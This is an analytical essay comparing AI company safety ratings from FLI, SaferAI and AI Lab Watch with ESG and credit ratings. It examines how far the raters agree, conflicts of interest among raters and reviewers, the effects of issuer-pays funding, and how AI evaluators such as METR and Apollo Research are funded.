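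A shared set of criteria might help. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues (2024) proposed seven criteria, graded from A to F, when they could find only one earlier proposal. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Their own 65 criteria are narrower and leave less room for interpretation, but they give no credit for sensible precautions missing from the list.

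Readers of AI Lab Watch raised the more basic question of what its scores meant. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Anders Lindström asked how to interpret a score of 100 per cent, or 50 or 37. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if its author did not feel great about them. Oliver Habryka, who helped to design the site, said the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts in a lot of text. That is a reasonable use for them, but it does not imply that a company scoring 20 per cent is four times as safe as one scoring 5.

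### Comparing FLI with SaferAI

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published ratings on the same day in July 2025, and five companies appear in both. The institute's scores are out of 4.3, and SaferAI's, as TIME reported them, are percentages.

| Company | FLI score | FLI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
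| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 22 | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. For n companies whose squared differences add up to D, it is 1 − 6D ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). Here that gives

1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7.

Five companies are too few to show that the two raters agree well. There are 120 ways to order five companies, and 14 of those would match FLI's order at least as well as the other rater's does. Two unrelated ratings would therefore agree this closely about 12 per cent of the time. Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both raters put ahead of the other three. Among those three, the raters agree only that Google DeepMind is ahead of xAI.

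The correlation between FLI's and SaferAI's rankings is also unstable, because it changes when two neighbouring companies swap places. FLI's July 2026 ranking puts Meta above xAI, and its correlation with the ranking in SaferAI's paper is 0.9. Timing can cause such a swap. FLI finished its July 2025 scoring before xAI released Grok 4, and xAI's score was then only 0.17 higher than Meta's.

The two ratings aren't fully independent either, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains. The same people also appear in several rating projects. Jessica Newman, for example, co-wrote the Berkeley risk management guide and was on the July 2025 panel listed in the *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025). The field is small, so raters may agree partly because they have read and advised each other.

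The raters disagree more about how good the best companies are. SaferAI's paper gives Anthropic's framework 34 per cent, while FLI's reviewers gave it a C+ in December 2025 and a B- in July 2026. Anthropic revised the framework in between, but the gap is probably due mainly to SaferAI's deliberately ambitious benchmark. A reader would think the framework fairly good or a failure depending on whether they saw only the B- or only the 34 per cent.

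### What ESG ratings suggest about the disagreement

Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies, a much larger sample. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Correlations were lowest for governance, averaging 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha for the six agencies was 0.55, below the minimum for tentative conclusions. The correlation between FLI's and SaferAI's ratings in July 2025 was 0.86 when calculated, like those for the ESG agencies, from scores instead of ranks, but that figure again rests on five companies, two of them far ahead of the rest.

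Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the formula by which each agency combined them, which reproduced the original ratings with 79 to 99 per cent accuracy. This let them separate three sources:

- Measurement (56 per cent): agencies judge the same thing by different evidence. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
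- Scope (38 per cent): agencies count different things. One might include lobbying and another leave it out.
- Weight (6 per cent): agencies consider the same things but differ on how much each matters.

Stelling and colleagues attribute their disagreements with FLI and AI Lab Watch to scope, since they count only frameworks. Measurement may also contribute. FLI's safety frameworks domain has the same scope as SaferAI's rating, but in July 2026 FLI's reviewers graded Google DeepMind slightly above Meta (C against C-), while SaferAI's paper puts Meta ahead by a point. Both gaps are small, and the companies revised their frameworks between the two ratings. There are too few raters and companies to split the disagreement into percentages the way Berg and colleagues did.

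If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, raters who argue about weights are addressing the least important source of disagreement. FLI's results are consistent with that, since removing a whole domain left the top four companies in the same order. Weights matter more to FLI's letter grades, because many companies are close to a grade boundary. Agreeing on what to rate would help more, but Berg and colleagues found that differences in measurement were the largest source of divergence even in the categories that agencies shared.

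Research on ESG ratings also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. After allowing for the company and the category, which agency gave the rating explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that ESG agencies usually assign analysts to companies instead of categories. FLI's reviewers grade all nine companies within a domain, which should help, although the same reviewer may grade several domains. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, but it is impossible to tell how much of that is a halo effect without the individual reviewers' grades. SaferAI's results look less affected, because a strong halo would have pulled each company's scores together. Microsoft scores 7 per cent on identifying risks and 28 per cent on treating them, while xAI scores 22 and 5 per cent.

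In the summary *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because there is no single measurable outcome to check them against. The same is probably true of AI safety ratings, at least for catastrophic risk. Credit ratings, by contrast, can eventually be checked against whether borrowers default.

### Whether the judges are neutral

FLI grades AI companies and also campaigns to restrict them. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million to rally support for AI regulation, starting in five American states. Energy Daily, reporting on the campaign, noted that the institute had drawn fierce criticism. An organisation with a cause can still grade fairly, but the campaigning matters more because the index overlaps with it in one place.

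One of FLI's indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until most scientists agree that developers can do so safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. FLI organised the statement, as both Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and FLI's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), report. It also asked its newsletter's readers to sign. The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter with a broad coalition behind it and does not mention FLI's part.

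The indicator for signing FLI's own statement, one of ten in the information-sharing domain, could have affected the headline grades. A few staff at Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but none of their leaders did. If reviewers therefore gave both companies no credit for it and weighed the ten indicators equally, dropping it would raise Anthropic's overall score by about 0.06, to 2.72, and OpenAI's by about 0.05, to 2.33. Anthropic would get a B- instead of a C+, and OpenAI would return to a C+. Reviewers may have given the indicator less weight or none, and FLI doesn't publish the information needed to check. But eWeek led its report on the July 2026 edition with the fact that no company did better than a C+, a result that may depend on this indicator.

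FLI's rationale is that signing commits a company to restraint where the risk is greatest. That is a fair reason to praise a signatory, but a signature is weak evidence of how carefully a company tests and secures its current models. Z.ai, for example, got an F for risk assessment even though its chief executive signed.

Grading companies on whether they answer FLI's survey is easier to defend, because the answers give outsiders information they would not otherwise have. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the rising response rate "shows that they care". Still, a company that declines loses marks both for the missing evidence and for declining. A company might also reasonably refuse to help a group that campaigns against its plans.

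Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk can object more broadly that part of the grade measures agreement with FLI. The index assesses whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a leader who sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated can lower the company's grade by saying so. FLI's grading sheet quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "The biggest risk could be missing out", and records that Meta's former president of global affairs compared the debate to a moral panic. The whole existential safety domain, a sixth of the grade, also rests on the assumption that the risk is serious enough to plan for now.

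FLI can reply, with good reason, that many of the people it grades share the assumption. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and it seems fair to ask a company that believes this what it plans to do about it. The reply is weaker for Mistral, whose leaders play the risk down. Removing the existential safety domain would still leave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order at the top, so the sceptic's objection applies mostly to how low the grades are.

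Mistral complains that the grading penalises open models because its customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. The complaint is fair for at least one indicator, which rewards companies for preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that gives its models away can hardly do that. But the indicator makes up less than 2 per cent of the grade at equal weights, and Mistral got an F in five domains. FLI first advises Mistral to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, which an open-weight developer could do as easily as anyone. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release models openly, and both got a C- for current harms where Mistral got an F. Mistral also argues, more convincingly, that open models let independent experts check them and keep a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone. None of FLI's 37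 indicators gives credit for that.

FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it does not define a conflict. Judging by FLI's short biographies, none of the seven works for a company in the index, but several have taken strong public positions. Stuart Russell signed the superintelligence statement, and David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. In a comment FLI published with the grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". These opinions are not financial conflicts, and it would be hard to find experts on AI risk who had no opinion about it. If the opinions make reviewers equally strict with every company, all the grades are lower but the ranking is the same.

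Sneha Revanur's position is more awkward. Revanur runs Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and helped to grade OpenAI the following year. Most people would call that a conflict of interest, however fairly Revanur graded. It could also have affected the result. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer who marked OpenAI a single step too low throughout would have lowered its overall score by about 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. That would not have moved OpenAI out of second place, because OpenAI was 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind.

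The published scores show no sign that Revanur held a grudge against OpenAI. OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 between July and December 2025, the period in which Encode received the subpoena, although the scores are averages and don't show how any one reviewer graded. Removing Revanur from the panel would also have caused a problem, because if a subpoena were enough to disqualify a reviewer, any rated company could get rid of a critic by sending one.

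## What happens when the rated party pays: the evidence from credit ratings

Doubts about FLI's reviewers mostly concern their opinions. The doubt about credit rating agencies is simpler, because most of their income comes from the companies they grade. Economists have had decades to measure how this affects the grades, and they can often compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond.

### Why the agencies changed who pays

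John Moody and the firms that followed him, including the predecessors of Standard & Poor's (S&P), sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. Under this subscriber-pays arrangement, an agency that rated borrowers too generously risked losing its customers.

In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. From then on a good rating was valuable to a borrower even if investors learned nothing from it, because more institutions could legally buy the bond.

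Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. The usual explanation is free-riding, since a bond rating is only a few letters long and subscribers could easily pass it on to people who hadn't paid. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, repeat the economist Lawrence White's observation that the change came just as cheap photocopying spread. Bush (2022), in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, adds that subscriptions did not bring in enough to pay for rating larger and more complicated markets. Issuers had a reason to pay because well-informed investors will accept a lower interest rate from a sound borrower. Once issuers paid, everybody else could read the ratings for free.

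The new arrangement made the agencies very profitable. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. By 2011, 99 per cent of the outstanding ratings from agencies with official US recognition (NRSROs) were issued under the issuer-pays model. S&P's list prices in 2008 went up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, a company borrowing $500 million would pay $212,500.

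### When inflating a grade pays

Suppose an agency thinks a bond is weak and the issuer wants a good grade. Let F be the fee the agency earns only if the grade is good, p the chance that investors later discover it inflated the grade, and R the future income it would then lose. Inflating pays when

F > p × R.

This simplifies a condition in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010). In the paper's model, the issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, so an agency earns nothing by proposing a bad one. The model assumes this because agencies typically got their fee only if they issued the rating. Investors learn that the agency lied only if the bond defaults, and then they ignore its ratings. An agency that made an honest mistake keeps its reputation. Real investors can't tell lies from mistakes so easily, so p is probably smaller in practice than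 in the model.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how easily the answer changes.

| Situation | F | p | R | p × R | Does inflating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $500,000 | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | No |
| A boom, when few weak bonds default | $500,000 | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| A rival agency takes much of the future business | $500,000 | 5% | $8 million | $400,000 | Yes |
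| The rival also forces the fee down | $300,000 | 5% | $8 million | $400,000 | No |
| A client with ten such deals threatens to leave | $5 million | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | Yes |

Bolton and colleagues expect rating inflation to be worst in booms, and p is only part of the reason. More investors then take ratings at face value, so a good grade sells more bonds and issuers will pay more for it. These investors aren't necessarily foolish, since a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns has little reason to check an agency's work.

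Politicians and regulators have often hoped that more competition would discipline the agencies. The formula alone can't settle whether it would, because a rival reduces both R and F (third and fourth rows of the table). R falls because each agency has less future income to protect, and F falls because a second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the case against competition rests mainly on ratings shopping, where an issuer can approach both agencies and publish only the better result. Over a broad range of assumptions, the market in the model worked better with one agency than with two, even though two ratings could in principle tell investors more.

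Shopping can inflate published ratings even when every agency is honest, and Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that the problem gets worse as assets get harder to assess. Suppose a bond deserves a BBB, and each agency has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly giving it an A. If the issuer asks three agencies that err independently and publishes only the highest rating, the chance that it can publish an A is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If the bond is more complicated and each agency's chance of making that mistake is 30 per cent, the issuer's chance rises to 66 per cent.

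### What happened when S&P switched

Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses that gap as a natural experiment. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improvement in the economy or in the bonds could not easily explain the rise, because both agencies rated the same bonds and Moody's charged issuers throughout.

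S&P's ratings rose as soon as bond issuers became its customers. The average increase was modest, about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The higher ratings cut interest rates by roughly 10 basis points, saving the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

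Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found the same kind of bias in modern corporate loans. Some loan contracts tie the borrower's interest rate to its credit rating. Disney signed one for $2.25 billion in 2005. Under it, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while a further downgrade to A- would have added one basis point to its interest rate, or up to about $225,000 a year. The cost of a downgrade therefore varies from one step to the next. If agencies ignored their clients' interests, that cost would not affect how often they downgraded.

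Rating agencies were less likely to downgrade companies whose loan contracts made a downgrade more expensive. When that cost was higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, about a quarter of its average. The effect was stronger for more profitable clients and where the agency's rating alone decided the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana compared the same borrowers, and often the same loan, over time, so it is hard to attribute the result to safer companies choosing these contracts. Even among companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, a shock that borrowers could hardly hide, the agencies were more lenient with those that had more to lose from a downgrade.

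The data run from 2001 to 2016, and the bias stayed largely stable over that period, even though S&P and Moody's paid large settlements to the US government over their conduct before the 2008 financial crisis and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the problem, since they charged an interest margin about 6 per cent higher when the conflict of interest was one standard deviation larger. They also sold those loans on more often and faster. The funds that bought the loans did not demand as much extra interest, so the cost of the inflated ratings probably fell on the investors who understood the problem least.

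### The dispute over Fitch

The evidence on competition is less settled. Fitch was a minor agency until the 1990s, when new owners and a series of mergers turned it into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the two halves of the period Becker and Milbourn studied, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in one part of the transport industry. This uneven growth let them test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more in industries where Fitch's market share grew more.

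They report that ratings from the two older agencies rose, matched bond prices less closely and predicted default less well where Fitch was stronger. In one version of the default test, which used S&P's ratings, companies rated as speculative where Fitch's share was low were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, which made the ratings much less useful to investors trying to tell risky companies from safe ones.

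Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995, and they also checked that accounting figures still predicted default well where Fitch was strong. The disagreement depends on how well each study's tests isolate Fitch's effect, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the 7.7 and 2.2 figures. S&P's switch in 1974 is clearer evidence that payment matters, and it doesn't depend on Fitch.

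### Mortgage securities

The agencies' great failure was in structured finance. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages or other debts and sell claims on the pool in slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, so the top one could be much safer than the underlying debts, and the agencies gave AAA, the highest grade, to tranches that made up most of the pool's value. Deals that pooled other securities in this way were called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The agency's decision about how much of a deal to rate AAA mattered most to the bank, because buyers of AAA tranches accepted lower interest and the bank kept the difference.

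*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data on 916 CDOs from one of the three main agencies to compare the AAA share supported by the agency's own model with the share the agency approved. Analysts raised the share above the model's figure in 84 per cent of cases, and on average their adjustments added 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the model supported 42.6 per cent and the agency approved 69.4 per cent. In the fifth with the largest, there was essentially no adjustment.

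The most likely good reasons for analysts to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance on the deal, did not explain the adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades later. These figures come from a 2009 draft, but the journal version by Griffin and Tang (2012) reports the same pattern, including the heavier downgrades. The agencies' main excuse, which S&P's president gave to Congress in 2008, was that virtually nobody had foreseen the collapse in house prices. That would excuse a bad model, but not an agency for being more generous than its own model.

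The rating agencies eventually downgraded to junk (below investment grade) more than 90 per cent of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). All 75 of the AAA securities issued in 2006 from one subprime lender, Long Beach, were also downgraded to junk. The subcommittee's full report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), notes that AAA investments had traditionally carried less than a 1 per cent chance of default.

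Agencies earned up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a CDO. The subcommittee found emails in which staff discussed delaying stricter criteria to protect market share. After the first wave of downgrades, a Moody's managing director wrote that the errors made the company look incompetent, or as if "we sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a little of both. Both explanations seem partly right. The collapse in house prices would have ruined many of these ratings however the agencies were paid, so the 90 per cent figure, which covers failures from every cause, doesn't show how much the fees contributed. The adjustments Griffin and Tang found are better evidence on the fees, though they cannot show what each analyst was thinking.

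Ratings shopping and pressure from rival agencies are hard to tell apart in these deals. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had asked several agencies and kept the most favourable rating. But in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, and that an agency raised its ratings when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. This evidence suggests that a second rating gave investors little protection, because each agency was responding to the other's standards.

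### The case for issuer-pays

Defenders of the issuer-pays model point out that issuers who hire an agency also show it unpublished plans and accounts, which Becker and Milbourn say agencies consider only when the issuer pays. Bush reports that before 1970 credit ratings did no better than other measures of risk, because everyone worked from the same public documents. There is some evidence that the private information helped. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and quicker at predicting default, compared with agencies that still charged investors. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from them also tended to earn more later. So part of the rise in S&P's ratings after 1974 may have reflected good news that S&P could not see before. Jiang and colleagues' finding that ratings rose only where the conflict was greater suggests that better information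 does not explain the whole rise, although issuers who paid more may also have shared more.

Private information did little to improve the mortgage ratings. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, criticises the agencies for not checking the facts they fed into their models, which he says sets them apart from other financial gatekeepers. The share of subprime loans with little or no documentation of the borrower's finances rose from 28.5 per cent in 2001 to 50.8 per cent in 2006, but the ratings did not change to reflect this.

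Coffee also argues that the failure was largely confined to structured finance, with no comparable problem in corporate bond ratings. Herpfer and Maturana's results mean that corporate ratings had problems too, but a somewhat lower chance of a downgrade is much less serious than the loss of nine AAA ratings in ten. The same agencies charged issuers in both markets, so the fee cannot be the only explanation. The agencies also depended more on individual clients for mortgage deals. When they mainly rated corporate bonds, no client brought in more than 1 per cent of their business. Mortgage deals came from a few investment banks, and in 2007 the top six underwriters had just over half the market. Each could threaten to take dozens of deals elsewhere, as in the last row of the table above. A former Moody's executive told the Senate that a manager there could lose his job over a small loss of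 market share.

The possibility of an unsolicited rating also protected the corporate bond market. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, using public accounts if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company gains little by shopping around for a higher rating. Agencies could not do this with mortgage deals, because the bank held the loan data and could withhold it.

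### Egan-Jones and the subscribers

If payment by issuers biases ratings, the obvious remedy is to go back to charging investors. The best-known test is Egan-Jones, a small American agency that built its business on investor subscriptions. It made its name in 2001 by cutting the energy company Enron to junk weeks before the large agencies did, and gained official recognition in 2007.

Egan-Jones's later record is less flattering. Nan Qin and Lei Zhou compared its ratings with those of S&P and Fitch in a 2023 study that the investment writer Joachim Klement summarises. Although issuers pay S&P, it was on average stricter than Egan-Jones, and it caught a larger share of coming defaults for any given number of false alarms, over both one and three years. Egan-Jones was sometimes better than Fitch at warning of defaults. Egan-Jones is only one small agency, and S&P has far more staff and more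 access to issuers, so the comparison can't settle which business model is better. Still, a reader who chose Egan-Jones over S&P because of who paid it would have had worse warnings. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping among agencies inflates ratings but argues that removing the issuer's fee would not by itself make them accurate.

The better argument for subscriber-funded agencies may be their effect on other agencies. Herpfer and Maturana cite Han Xia (2014), who found that investor-paid ratings can discipline issuer-paid ones. An inflated AAA is harder to defend when another agency has rated the same bond BBB.

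Subscribers also have interests of their own. An investor who already owns a bond loses money if its rating falls, and Coffee points out that many fund managers want high, stable ratings that let them hold risky, high-yielding securities. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants acting as raters leaned towards the position their investor clients held. The bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably more likely to notice it.

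In January 2013 Egan-Jones settled charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had exaggerated its experience in its 2008 application to rate governments and asset-backed securities. It had claimed 150 ratings of asset-backed issuers when, according to the SEC, it had published none. Egan-Jones lost its official status in both fields for at least 18 months. It had made the false statements three years before it lowered the credit rating of the United States in July 2011, a downgrade that came three weeks before S&P's and invited suspicion that the case was retaliation.

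The second case, in 2022, was about conflicts of interest, the oldest problem of the issuer-pays model. Egan-Jones had been the standard example of the subscriber model, but by then it had begun selling ratings to issuers as well. The SEC found that its founder, Sean Egan, had helped set a client's rating while also taking part in sales to that client, and that the agency had rated a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its revenue, which SEC rules forbid. The agency and Egan paid about $2 million in penalties.

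### Ratings for private loans

Egan-Jones found its new customers in private credit, the loans that investment funds make to companies directly instead of through a bank or the bond market. Life insurers buy a great deal of this debt. American insurance regulators partly base the capital an insurer must hold against a loan on the loan's credit rating, so a better rating frees money for other investments. Many of these loans carry a private rating, which the agency shows to the lenders and regulators but does not publish.

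In private credit, it hardly matters whether the borrower or the insurer pays for the rating, because a generous grade gets the borrower a lower interest rate and the insurer a lower capital requirement. Policyholders would lose from an inflated grade, but they never see it. Herpfer and Maturana cite a model by Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) in which regulators' reliance on ratings can by itself lead agencies to inflate them, and this seems likely to apply to private credit. Because the ratings are secret, competitors and journalists also have no chance to notice an absurd grade.

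In 2025 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that insurers' growing use of smaller rating agencies could produce inflated assessments. That November Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, compared insurers' search for friendly ratings to what happened with subprime mortgages. Since January 2026 the insurance commissioners' analysts have been able to challenge a rating they think is three or more notches too high, a notch being the smallest step on the scale. So far the worry is based mostly on incentives, since few of the rated loans have been through a long recession.

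### Where payment does most harm

Fees from the rated party do the most damage when that party also chooses the rater and can switch to another. S&P's corporate ratings stayed useful for decades while issuers paid for them, with a bias of a fraction of a rating category, because each client was small and could not escape a rating by refusing to pay. By contrast, there were few mortgage banks, and they brought repeat business and controlled the evidence. Their deals were so complicated that analysts had a lot of discretion, and the boom delayed the defaults that would have exposed bad ratings. Rules that rewarded a high grade regardless of its accuracy made the problem worse, and may be doing so again with private loans.

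A rater that charged frontier developers for safety grades would share most of the mortgage market's weaknesses. The developers hold most of the evidence, and catastrophes are so rare that p, the chance of an inflated grade being exposed, is tiny. There are also very few possible clients. If the nine companies in FLI's index paid equal shares of the rater's fees, each would supply 11 per cent of its income, which is over the limit for credit rating agencies that Egan-Jones broke.

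## What AI raters depend on: donors, contracts and access

FLI refuses money from the companies it grades, so none of them can buy a better grade. But it still needs other funding, and the companies hold most of the evidence it would like to see. SaferAI is in much the same position, as are the assessors who test unreleased models with a developer's permission, though those assessors have made more concessions to get access.

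### Donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances* page. More than half went to other charities as grants, and $5.8 million went to media and outreach. The accounts don't show what the index costs, but it is probably a small share, since the reviewers are volunteers. FLI raised little money that year and made up the difference from an endowment. Part of that endowment came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and by far FLI's largest donor.

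FLI accepts no money from Big Tech, governments or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Elon Musk paid for an early FLI grant programme, and FLI now lists his AI company among those whose money it refuses.

An endowment protects a rater well because no donor can threaten to stop giving. Buterin has since said that his gift did not imply agreement with FLI's political stance, and warned that big campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and his public disagreement is some evidence of this.

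FLI's stated refusals do not cover people who invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has donated to FLI and sits on its five-member board. Anthropic, which has the best grade in FLI's index, announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round. The reviewers, not the directors, set the grades, and FLI says Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the rest of the board. Readers of the index would still want to know about such an investment.

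Other assessors have similar connections. Anthropic's 2021 announcement also named Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz as investors. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, gives money to METR. Open Philanthropy, whose grants came mostly from Moskovitz's fortune, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. None of this shows that a donor asked for a favour. Few very rich people worry about AI risk, and several of them invested in a company that seemed to share their concern.

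METR has the widest range of donors of the three. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would spend the money on testing how well AI systems act on their own. Since then it has received money from foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Unlike METR, FLI does not accept government money.

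METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from people who work at frontier developers. Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, had earlier written that it was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR still has another conflict because it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models, for engineering and research as well as for evaluations.

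SaferAI raises money on a smaller scale. Manifund, a charitable funding website, lists a SaferAI project to fund general support and the hiring of two machine learning researchers. A rater that raises money for two salaries at a time is much more exposed to one donor changing their mind than a rater with an endowment.

Dependence on donors probably affects how harshly these organisations grade more than which company they favour. Most of the donors think advanced AI is dangerous, and a rater that concluded the companies had the risk under control might struggle to get its next grant. As with reviewers who hold strong opinions about AI risk, this would lower all the grades but leave the ranking unchanged.

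### Assessors that charge the developers

Unlike METR, Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. The reason given in its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones, where evaluators get a fair market price. Apollo accepts no payment that depends on the result, refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

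These rules remove the crudest kind of pressure, which in the credit rating example was the fee an agency earned only for a good grade. But a developer can still hire a different evaluator next time, and the hope of repeat business gave a handful of mortgage banks power over the rating agencies. Apollo has even fewer potential clients than those agencies had.

In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and started building products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy will still pay for some of its research and governance work. Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.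 One of those seats will exist only when the board grows.

Selling products to the companies it evaluates would give Apollo a familiar conflict of interest.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo plans to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, some of which are likely to be developers whose models it tests.

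Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its auditors. A company that disliked a result could no longer punish the assessor by hiring another. If contributions were voluntary, the companies could still jointly cut them, and the plan relies on their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to start the fund. Koivula was a fellow at FLI and Tlaie at SaferAI when they wrote the proposal, so they also had an interest in the matter.

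### One person's website

AI Lab Watch had little need for donors or contracts, but it depended on one person, Stein-Perlman, who stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The notice gives no reason and leaves open a return or a handover to someone else. The old scores stayed online, and readers who miss the notice could think they are current. Ratings become more useful over successive editions because readers can see which developers are improving, but a rater who works alone can't promise another edition.

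### What outside raters can see

SaferAI relies entirely on published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also uses its own survey, with 16 questions on whistleblowing and only three on the models that companies use internally, which outsiders know least about.

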